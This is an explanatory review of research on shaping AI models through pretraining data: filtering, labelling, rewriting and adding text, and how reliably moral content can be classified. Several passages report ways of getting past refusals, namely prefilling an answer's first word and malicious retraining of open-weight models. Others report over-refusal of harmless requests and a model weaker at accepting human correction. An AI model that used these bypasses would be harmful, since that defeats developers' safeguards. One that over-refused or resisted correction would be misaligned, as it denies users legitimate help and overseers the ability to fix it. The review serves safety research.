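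On the standard test of the models' knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options.

| Test | Unfiltered | Stricter filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
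| Weapons-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25% on all three tests, so the filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test. The milder filter caused almost no loss of general knowledge.

When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, however, the models answered questions about it well. Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model can search the web. A post-training method that disrupts how a model processes dangerous material did help with this, and the researchers recommend combining it with filtering.

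### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Anyone can retrain a model that is free to download, and safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and found substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguard.

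They concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder. The dataset they used, similar datasets and the accompanying tests cost their makers more than $200,000 in total.

This resistance may also be weaker than it first appeared. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a preparatory step, which takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged, nearly closed the gap in relearning speed between the filtered and unfiltered models over a short run. They did not repeat the full 10,000 steps, so it is unclear how much of the original result holds.

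### Filtering by token

Deleting a whole document because of one unwanted sentence wastes the rest, but keeping the document lets that sentence through. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, January 2026) tested a finer method that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document.

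Researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it from a model without damaging the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier labeled each token in context, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They wanted it to flag the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not only the last word. They then either let the model read the flagged tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

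For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering by token harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering by document. This advantage grew with model size. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth after document filtering.

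The researchers also trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and rarely refused anything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering would therefore work better than document filtering for a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject and decline questions about it.

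When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In larger models, a more aggressive threshold compensated for a poor classifier but also made the models worse at everything else.

The figure of 7,000 measures how far a model has fallen behind, and it doesn't mean that catching up takes 7,000 times the effort. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts new medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering, roughly the length of a novel, and 230,000 after token filtering. Rathi and Radford's results imply a wider gap between the two methods, roughly ninefold in a model nearly twice the size, but retraining still took a tiny fraction of the text used in pretraining.

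These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance experiment, probably because the two studies measured different things. A model can quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which improves its predictions even before it learns the particular facts needed to answer specialist questions.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger measure: at regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the documents the filter had removed. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. But on medical exam questions, the measure's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer retraining run.

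### Filtering again with the improved model

If a filtered corpus produces a better model, that model might make a better filter. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes filtering in repeated rounds. A developer trains a model, has it score every document against a written set of principles, deletes the worst, and trains a new model on what remains, which then scores the documents in the next round. The rounds must eventually stop because each one can only shrink the corpus. At that point, the model scores none of its training documents badly enough to delete.

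The argument for repeated filtering is that if each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, only (1 − p)^n of the original amount is left after n rounds. In the example of a billion documents, with p at 90%, the 500,000 unwanted documents left after one round would fall to 50,000 after two and 5,000 after three.

The benefit of repeated filtering depends on each round catching documents that the previous one missed. A second filter that misses the same kinds of documents as the first would find almost nothing new. Young acknowledges that later rounds would have to deal with subtler cases and might catch fewer of them, but points out that even a weaker second round is better than none.

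The loss of harmless documents is a more serious problem, and the decay formula leaves it out. If the classifier still wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents, the second round in the example removes 450,000 unwanted documents and 19.5 million harmless ones. Precision falls from 18% to about 2%. By the third round it is about 0.2%, and the developer has discarded a total of 58.5 million harmless documents. Unless the filter becomes much more precise as the unwanted text gets rarer, each round removes fewer unwanted documents but about the same number of harmless ones.

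Young says that the proposal has not been tested experimentally. The nearest test is in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), where a model repeatedly chose part of its own next batch of training data from captioned pictures. It outperformed a model trained without filtering, and its selection was about as useful as one made by a strong existing model. But the model selected for quality, and learning to spot mismatched captions does not necessarily make a model better at spotting cruelty.

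Rathi and Radford provide some indirect, mixed evidence. They trained a strong classifier on labels produced by a weak one. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels applied to single tokens, but did worse when they applied to whole documents, as in Young's proposal.

A model that has seen little harmful text may also be worse at recognising it. Young expects such text to stand out as unusual to a model trained on a clean corpus. This may be right for slurs and threats, but it seems less likely for a polite essay that reaches a vile conclusion.

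Even if the gains were small, filtering would have the advantage that people can read a sample of the final corpus and estimate how much objectionable text remains. This is much easier than inspecting the inside of a model. But reading documents one at a time would not reveal harm that comes from combining several harmless ones.

### From facts to values

Contempt for the poor would be harder to filter out than the weapons-related biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. The biology appears in relatively few documents and uses distinctive terms, while contempt for the poor turns up in jokes, novels, comment threads and arguments about tax, usually in ordinary words. A blocklist would have few terms to match, and a classifier strict enough to catch most cases would also delete a lot of writing about poverty.

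Models also seem to learn their moral ideas from across the web. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* attributes the moral distinctions in base models to ordinary prediction of web text. *One Model, Many Morals* found matches with general web pages, which is consistent with that explanation. Neither study removed any text to see what would change, so the evidence is indirect.

More direct but discouraging evidence comes from filtering out toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that two other groups (Maini and others; Li and others) trained without toxic or otherwise harmful material. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful retraining.

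They speculate that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A model can show a propensity without knowing anything in particular. The results so far fit this explanation.

Rathi and Radford's explanation of their refusal results suggests the same conclusion. A model trained without medical text can recognize medical questions by their unfamiliar words, but a model trained without abusive text has no such simple cue, because it has seen nearly all the words that abusers use in other settings.

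Keeping a model ignorant is also the wrong goal for most values. A model doesn't need instructions for making a weapon, but it can't be honest without knowing what a lie is, or warn a user about a cruel plan without recognising cruelty. Developers need to influence which option the model tends to choose when it understands both, and deleting documents that favour one of them is an uncertain way to do that.

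Some researchers are more optimistic. Rathi and Radford expect their findings to extend to filtering for a model's character, and Chen and colleagues suggest removing research that describes how AI systems could deceive their overseers. Chen and colleagues' suggestion is more promising because such research is a fairly compact body of technical knowledge. The drop that Tice and colleagues saw after filtering suggests that removing text can shift a model's tendencies somewhat, at least when the subject has its own vocabulary.

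Filters for offensive text are already common, and they rely mainly on vocabulary. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four of them on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned gender or national origin. Two people reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the share across a whole corpus could be quite different.

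The mistakes were also uneven. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words picked out 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The researchers also cite a sentence that named a lesbian and a Black drag queen as the most compelling characters, which automated systems flagged but the two reviewers would have kept.

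## Is it better to label, rewrite or outweigh objectionable text than to remove it?

A developer who finds abusive text in a corpus can delete it, label it as abusive, have a model rewrite it, or add enough text about good conduct to outweigh it. In most experiments with abusive or otherwise harmful text, the last three options have worked better than deletion alone. But the models were small, and much of the protection disappears when an outsider can retrain the model.

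### Must a model know wrongdoing to avoid it?

The case for keeping objectionable text is that a model can't learn to recognise what it has never seen. A model trained without racist insults may not detect that a user is asking for one, or that it has just written one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to people who give offence because they don't know how many forms it can take. The paper also cites research suggesting that post-training bypasses the mechanisms behind toxic text without removing them. It argues that if those mechanisms remain anyway, the model might as well learn clearly what to avoid.

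The argument for removal is that a clever prompt can get round a refusal, but nobody can extract from a model what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with filtering out weapons-related biology supports this. Rathi and Radford's medical experiment showed that a model doesn't always need to know a subject to decline questions about it. However, models trained on less toxic text have been harder to teach to handle toxic requests.

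A model can infer deleted information from the text that remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this by training small models on invented facts about drugs and their effects. They classed statements naming a drug's side effects as acceptable and statements naming a drug that would cause a given harm as harmful. They removed every harmful statement from one model's corpus, then taught the model to refuse requests for such drugs. When they supplied the first word of its answer, which often gets a model past a refusal, it named a harmful drug 31% of the time. After further training on harmless material, the rate was 43%. The model had learned that drug B leads to heart failure, so it could name drug B when asked for a drug that causes heart failure.

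Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. A developer who wants a model to lack this knowledge entirely may therefore have to delete a lot of useful text as well.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues tested the case for keeping bad text in training data. They trained Olmo models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web dataset, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and varied 4chan's share of the total from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

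The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan in their training data rose, up to 20%. But the 4chan text also gave the models a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A neural network stores more concepts than it can keep separate, so a rare concept tends to overlap with unrelated ones, and suppressing it disturbs them too. The overlap shrinks with more examples. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity detected toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan than in the one trained without it.

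The researchers then tried to suppress the toxicity, mainly by steering, which means finding the pattern of internal activity associated with toxic text and pushing the model away from it as it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

| What the researchers did after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
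| Trained it on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Trained it on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Steered it weakly | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Steered it strongly | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic after every method was applied, though the difference was small when the method used example conversations. Strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's, but weak steering did little damage to either. The steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data. Above that share they became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model.

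These results come from small models trained on little text. The models with 4chan data also read more text in total, which may account for some of the difference. "Toxicity" here means whatever one automated scorer flags, so the finding may not extend to a politely worded argument for cruelty. C4 had already lost most of its toxic text, so the experiment is a better argument against very strict filtering than for seeking out abusive text. Anyone who used the base model trained with 4chan data without steering it would get more toxic output.

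### Labelling text as good or bad

A model trained on objectionable text normally learns to imitate it. Conditional training tries to prevent this by labelling which text is objectionable and which is not. Earlier researchers had labelled whole documents for other purposes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to pretraining and found that labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents.

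In conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence, and a program puts a marker meaning "good" before the acceptable sentences and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest. The model trains on all of it, so it still learns vocabulary and facts from the bad sentences. Ordinary pretraining estimates P(sentence | preceding text), the probability of a sentence given what came before, while conditional training estimates P(sentence | preceding text, marker). When someone uses the model, the software supplies the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

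Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the models' writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method worked much less well when applied only after ordinary pretraining. Of the five methods they compared, including filtering, conditional training gave the best balance between clean output and general ability. But filtering did better on a coding test, and a method that penalises bad sentences made models more resistant to prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes these experiments.

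The thesis adds that later work got good results on toxicity by labelling only part of the corpus. Other researchers have used labels for different purposes. *Introspective X Training* (2026) labels text by quality, and finds that models perform better when low-quality text is labelled and kept than when it is discarded. The advantage grows with the amount of computing, which fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models can do best with no filter. *Steerable by Design* (2026) applies conditional pretraining to a 3-billion-parameter model, using 53.8 billion tokens, about sixteen times as much text as Korbak and colleagues used. It processes the text in short segments and uses the internal features that each segment activates in an existing Google model.

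Li, Tang and colleagues put the label after the text instead of before it. After every hundred words or so, a small classifier labels the text "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" label ends the passage. The model learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is "unsafe". In the invented medical world, this lowered the two rates of harmful answers to 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on harmless questions. The researchers had also removed explicitly harmful statements from the labelled corpus, so the experiment measures what labels add to filtering, not whether they can replace it.

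The researchers also trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that was trained on the labels only in post-training. But its resistance to retraining relied on two safeguards that only a developer hosting the model can enforce. One is mixing a few of the original training examples into whatever data a customer supplies. Without the safeguards, the share of harmful requests that succeeded after malicious retraining rose from 7% to 79.5%. Labelling is therefore a poor way to keep people from getting weapons instructions out of a model that anyone can download, because the model has still been trained on those instructions.

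### Rewriting text with context

*Safety Pretraining* combines removal, rewriting, addition and labelling in a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe four steps:

1. Classifiers score each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful).
2. A language model rewrites documents with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts and other formats that explain why the material is sensitive.
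3. A model turns documents with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and says why. It then turns these conversations into articles of moral education.
4. A program inserts a warning marker at random points in harmful text. When the finished model writes, the software looks one token ahead and drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

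Rewriting with context means keeping the information and explaining what is wrong with it. The researchers' example is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original says that two of the Black victims are still hanging in the picture and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism. The excerpt the researchers print adds a moral judgement but drops the city, the year and the souvenir trade, which a historian might consider the most revealing fact on the page.

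Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Directly after safety training, nearly all of them failed on every model. The differences appeared after the models had trained further on harmless mathematics problems:

| Pretraining corpus | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
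| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With moral education also added | 20.0% |
| With warning markers and the look-ahead method | 8.4% |

Keeping only the safest documents made the model easier to misuse than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues say that the model had never seen unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures the gain from refusals was larger, at 8.5 points compared with 5.1. Each step built on the previous ones, so the figures don't show how well any of them would work alone.

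Maini and colleagues report no loss of performance on general tasks and no increase in needless refusals in their own test. Minder and colleagues, however, found that the released model refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their own models. Different post-training lowered this to 17%, but more attacks then succeeded. After Li, Tang and colleagues retrained the released model on harmful examples, more than 75% of harmful requests succeeded, and more than 60% did even with the look-ahead method.

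A lighter form of rewriting changes only the offending words. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this lowered the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18 in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that removal reduced social bias more than rewriting did. When a model rewrote the toxic sentences, about 3% of a very small corpus, performance improved slightly but bias hardly fell, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. Deleting the sentences reduced bias significantly and harmed performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much.

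### Training a chosen character from the start

Minder and colleagues leave the harmful text unchanged and add a comment on it. They wrote a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and power. A language model then wrote short reflections on about 51 million documents, roughly 10% of the corpus, in the first person as a character who holds those values. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had marked as harmful, and the rest was harmless. Each reflection follows the same marker that later introduces the assistant's replies, so the model being trained learns to write as this character throughout pretraining. The researchers call the method synthetic persona pretraining.

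They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with the reflections throughout, only at the end, at both stages or not at all. They trained another model without the harmful documents. In one test, the models had to choose which of four actions fits the constitution. For example, a town wants more households to compost, and the right answer is to share the data and let people decide, without shaming them or enrolling them automatically. The model with reflections throughout chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

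The model with reflections throughout made risky choices 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model on dilemmas about the conduct of AI systems, which the training had not covered. Neither filtering nor adding the reflections only at the end produced such an improvement. The exception was resistance to human correction, where the ordinary model did best. This is worrying because developers rely on being able to correct a model whose values turn out to be wrong. Against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a refusal), reflections added only at the end worked at least as well as reflections throughout.

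The advantage on the dilemmas depended on post-training. It was under three points in the base models and reached 18 only after training on example conversations written in the same character's voice. But the reflections also had an effect that post-training alone did not. When the researchers removed every example conversation that cited a particular article, the model with reflections still cited it 21% as often as before, while the ordinary model never cited it.

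This is still an early test. The method's advantage on the dilemmas was only about two points in a smaller model, and the evidence that it grows with scale comes from just two model sizes. The researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to fixed answers, because models this small often hedged or refused when writing freely. They didn't test the models as agents or put them through reinforcement learning. The comparison with filtering is also weak, because when a stronger model checked documents that the classifier had put in its most severe category, it agreed on only 2.7% of them and judged 61% harmless.

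It also isn't settled whether this kind of training should begin at the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the methods of *Safety Pretraining* fixed and varied when they were introduced. Models that generated text in the ordinary way were often most robust when they had first trained on safe text alone for 20% to 60% of pretraining, but introducing the methods from the beginning worked better with a safety-aware way of generating text.

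### Comparing the four operations

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer is worried about what the model knows or how it behaves. Removal is the best-supported choice for dangerous knowledge, since the other three leave most of it in the model. For abuse and bad conduct, labels and added text have worked better. Tice and colleagues, for instance, got a larger improvement from adding stories about well-behaved AI systems than from filtering.

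| Operation | Effect | Cost | Loss of knowledge | What an outsider with the corpus can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Strong against specialised knowledge, weak or harmful against misuse in general | Low | High if the filter is broad | Whether bad text remains, but not what is missing |
| Label | Large reduction in toxic output while the developer controls the model | Low | Very little | Every label, against the text it describes |
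| Rewrite | Mixed, and better alongside refusals and moral education | High | Details can disappear | The new text, but not what it left out |
| Add | Better choices in tests, if post-training supports them | Moderate to high | None directly, though abilities may suffer a little | The added text, if the developer marks it |

Minder and colleagues used about 579 hours of processor time to score 1.15 trillion tokens with a classifier. Removal and simple labelling require only this step. Writing the reflections took about 13,000 hours, twice as long as training the 3-billion-parameter model. That time depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be a much smaller share of the total computation for a large commercial model. Rewriting needs far more new text. Maini and colleagues generated 100 billion tokens, compared with 2.7 billion tokens of reflections.

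Labelling is the easiest operation to inspect because the original text and the developer's judgement of it appear together. With removal or rewriting, an outsider would also need the original corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues propose a safety report card for every dataset, showing the spread of its safety scores and the frequency of harmful phrases. That would help outsiders compare corpora, but the scores would be only as reliable as the classifier that produced them, and Minder and colleagues found the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* very unreliable.

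## Can moral content be recognised reliably enough to select by it?

Removing, labelling and rewriting text all depend on a classifier that can find the right text. Moral content is harder to recognise than most of what developers look for. Today's language models usually match majority opinion on short, clear moral cases, and they can estimate roughly how a corpus leans on political issues. That isn't enough to judge individual pages, because a text's moral attitude often depends on tone and context, and careful readers disagree about it. Filters that developers built for other purposes already affect whose moral views enter a corpus.

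### Why a moral label is harder to give than a topic label

A page about football uses the vocabulary of football, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. A moral label depends on the writer's attitude to what the page describes, and the words may not state that attitude. Suppose a web page contains this passage from a novel:

> The overseer whipped the boy until he stopped crying, then sat down to breakfast. He told his guests it had been a good morning's work.

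Most readers would take this as a condemnation of cruelty, although nobody in it condemns anything.

A filter based on a list of obscenities would keep the passage, which contains none. If the novelist had made the overseer use a racial slur, the same filter might delete the whole page. A filter based on violent words might flag the passage for "whipped", but it would then also flag many recipes for whipped cream.

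A toxicity classifier scores text by how closely it resembles examples people labelled abusive. The passage would probably get a low score because it insults nobody. Adding the slur would probably raise the score, even though quoting it makes the overseer look worse.

A language model acting as a judge could recognise the irony, but its answer would depend on the question. The passage depicts violence against a child without endorsing it, so a filter for depictions of such violence would delete the novel, while a filter for endorsements should keep it. The judge also sees only the text it is given. The same two sentences could be a boast in a slaveholder's memoir, and nothing in them shows which book they came from.

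Historical documents can imply a moral view without expressing any judgement. A nineteenth-century newspaper notice offering a reward for a runaway slave may be polite, yet it takes slavery for granted. A museum's page may reprint the same notice word for word to condemn slavery.

### How far do human readers agree?

Developers train and test classifiers on human labels, so disagreement among labellers limits what a classifier can be shown to do. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, had two annotators read 200 documents from the Olmo 3 corpus and judge whether each supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged about 0.65, but it was 0.89 for environmental protection and only 0.48 for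 restrictive financial policy. Writers often state political positions like these openly.

Training helps annotators agree, but it also changes what they find. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people decided whether each of 150 passages was moralising. The three researchers who had worked on the project longest agreed with one another most. Familiarity with the project's definition seems to lead people to detect more moralising, because the everyday notion is narrower. Experts may therefore agree because they have learned the same definition, and other readers might still reject their labels.

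Taking a majority vote hides the difficulty of labelling ambiguous passages. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) discusses an earlier comparison which concluded that language models were better than people at recognising moral values in text. That comparison used only labels backed by a strict majority, which excluded the more ambiguous passages. A developer curating a corpus must decide what to do with every page, including the ambiguous ones.

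### Moral-judgement datasets and Delphi

Researchers first looked for moral content with word lists. Vida and colleagues surveyed 92 papers and found that 35 used the same list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which groups words under moral concerns such as care and fairness. Word lists remain common in applied work, although *Beyond Human Judgment* notes that their precision is poor compared with that of language models.

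Around 2020, several groups began collecting human judgements of described situations instead. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, reviewed 45 of the resulting datasets. Their diagram of which datasets borrowed from which connects 27 of the 45, and most of those go back to ETHICS, Scruples or Social-Chem-101. A flaw in one of these three can therefore reappear in many datasets that look independent. All three draw mainly on Reddit and on paid online workers. Much of the Reddit material comes from a forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

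The best-known product of this work is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A visitor typed in a situation and Delphi returned a verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines 1.7 million judgements from earlier datasets. Delphi handled some changes of context well. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

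*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts matched those of the paid workers 92.8% of the time on new examples from the same collection. Without examples to follow, OpenAI's GPT-3 matched them 60.2% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%. The comparison favoured Delphi because only it had trained on judgements from that collection.

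Visitors soon found absurd verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. People also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that the trouble lay in the task and that better accuracy would not cure it. They made several objections:

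- A short text is a poor substitute for a situation. Their example is "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. People also resolve some dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.
- Many of the labels aren't moral. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not unethical.
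- Averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox, which has a true weight, but a majority can be wrong about morality. Hostility to Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe.
- Moral views change through argument, and a model trained on one moment's answers leaves no room for dissent.
- Delphi's makers called it descriptive, but a program that tells people what is wrong is making normative judgements.

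Jiang and colleagues concede part of this. They say that Delphi predicts the judgements of particular participants, mostly educated white Americans, and that they don't necessarily endorse those judgements. They defend the method by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that studying people's verdicts on many cases could reveal the patterns in their morality. Rawls later added that general principles must sometimes overrule those verdicts, and Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi learns from verdicts without applying such principles.

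A developer sorting a corpus has a more modest aim, because the classifier only has to identify what view a text takes, not judge whether that view is right. The objection to averaging therefore has less force, at least until someone uses the labels to decide what to delete. Whose judgement should count in that decision is a separate question. The objection about missing context still applies in full, as the example of the overseer's breakfast shows.

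Another problem with the datasets behind Delphi is that they mostly label deeds, such as killing a bear, while a curator needs to know whether a page about killing a bear expresses approval of it. A classifier can be excellent at judging the deed without having learned to recognise approval.

### What a few changed words can do

Moral Stories is one of the datasets in the Norm Bank. Paid workers wrote each story around a social norm and gave it a moral and an immoral action, with consequences for each. The paper introducing the dataset reports that a classifier given this information told the moral actions from the immoral ones with 99.8% accuracy.

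Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, built a similar classifier, which scored 99.55% on the original test. He then edited stories so that the right answer changed, sometimes by altering only three to five words. In one, a child who had given her classmates cigarettes now gave them candy cigarettes. On 188 such edits, accuracy fell to 51.6%, about chance. On the 23 that changed only an object, it fell to 26%, so the classifier usually gave the same answer as before.

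Fitzgerald also kept the events the same but changed how the story presented them, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". Accuracy fell to 77% when the wording stated a false verdict and to 59% when it only implied one. Changing the characters' names or genders made no difference.

One person wrote the edits and decided the right answers, and some of the groups were tiny. The classifier was also small and of an older type. But a small classifier is what a developer can afford to run over billions of pages, so the result is relevant to curation even if the best models would do better. It shows that a classifier can score almost perfectly on a dataset's own test and still miss the detail that decides the case.

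### How well do current models do?

Newer models do much better on ready-made cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three human annotators judge each of 500 short items from ETHICS, and gave the same items to several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of them. The annotators agreed with one another about as often, so these models had little room to improve by this measure. On the justice items, the three models scored between 82% and 88%.

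There was less agreement on the reasons. When annotators judged an everyday action to be wrong, they chose which of ten principles it violated, such as harm, honesty or gratitude. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles both parties chose divided by the number either chose. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models.

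Those reasons matter more than the verdicts to a developer who wants, for example, more text that values honesty. The figures suggest that even people would often disagree about which texts qualify. They also suggest that using one leading model to check another would be falsely reassuring, because the models resemble each other more than they resemble people.

All of these items were short and clear, and the researchers had chosen them for their moral interest. Few web pages are like that. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find the moral issue when they aren't told which details matter. Members of the public compared answers from six models with answers from ordinary people. On twelve published scenarios, four of the six models were better than people at identifying the morally important features, and none was worse. On twelve new scenarios,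 from which the researchers had removed morally loaded language, three of the six did worse than people and none did better. Professional philosophers did no better than the public either.

The test had only twelve scenarios, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may have closed the gap. But the result fits *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), which found that language models missed much of the moral content in a detection test, even with carefully designed prompts. If models rely on loaded words, a filter will find sermons but miss texts such as runaway notices, whose moral content isn't stated in those words.

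Running the best model over a whole corpus is usually too expensive, as with Anthropic's weapons filter, so a curator can expect at most that model's accuracy, and probably less.

### Selection by filters with no moral purpose

Developers already make moral selections without trying to. The web dataset C4 excludes any page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that this rule removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only about a third fell into mainly sexual groups, while others dealt with subjects such as medicine and law.

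Quality filters have a similar effect. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, recreated the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and popular links from Reddit. They ran it on articles from about 1,400 American high-school newspapers, and it was more likely to pass those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores didn't track the factual reliability of news sources or the literary acclaim of books.

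In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million passages in which website owners describe themselves, and used them to see whose pages ten common filters would remove. Some of the quality filters in effect selected by topic, favouring certain occupations and interests. Filters meant to keep English text missed English from some parts of the world.

None of these studies measured moral views. People of different places, classes and professions plausibly differ in what they praise and blame, so a filter that favours text by some of them would also favour their opinions. But nobody has yet shown how much this changes the moral content of a corpus.

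Newer filters take their standard of quality from a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular public dataset, developers had Meta's Llama 3 rate web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. Lowering the threshold to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. The one-point change therefore determines whether over 4 trillion tokens are kept, and these presumably include a great deal of advice, argument and complaint that nobody wrote to educate.

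The developers' choices also shape filters that, like Olmo 3's, learn from examples of good and poor text. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), most of the experimentation on such a filter went into choosing the good examples. When a language model chooses the examples, its biases also affect the filter, as *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) acknowledges of its use of GPT-4o mini to judge lines of text.

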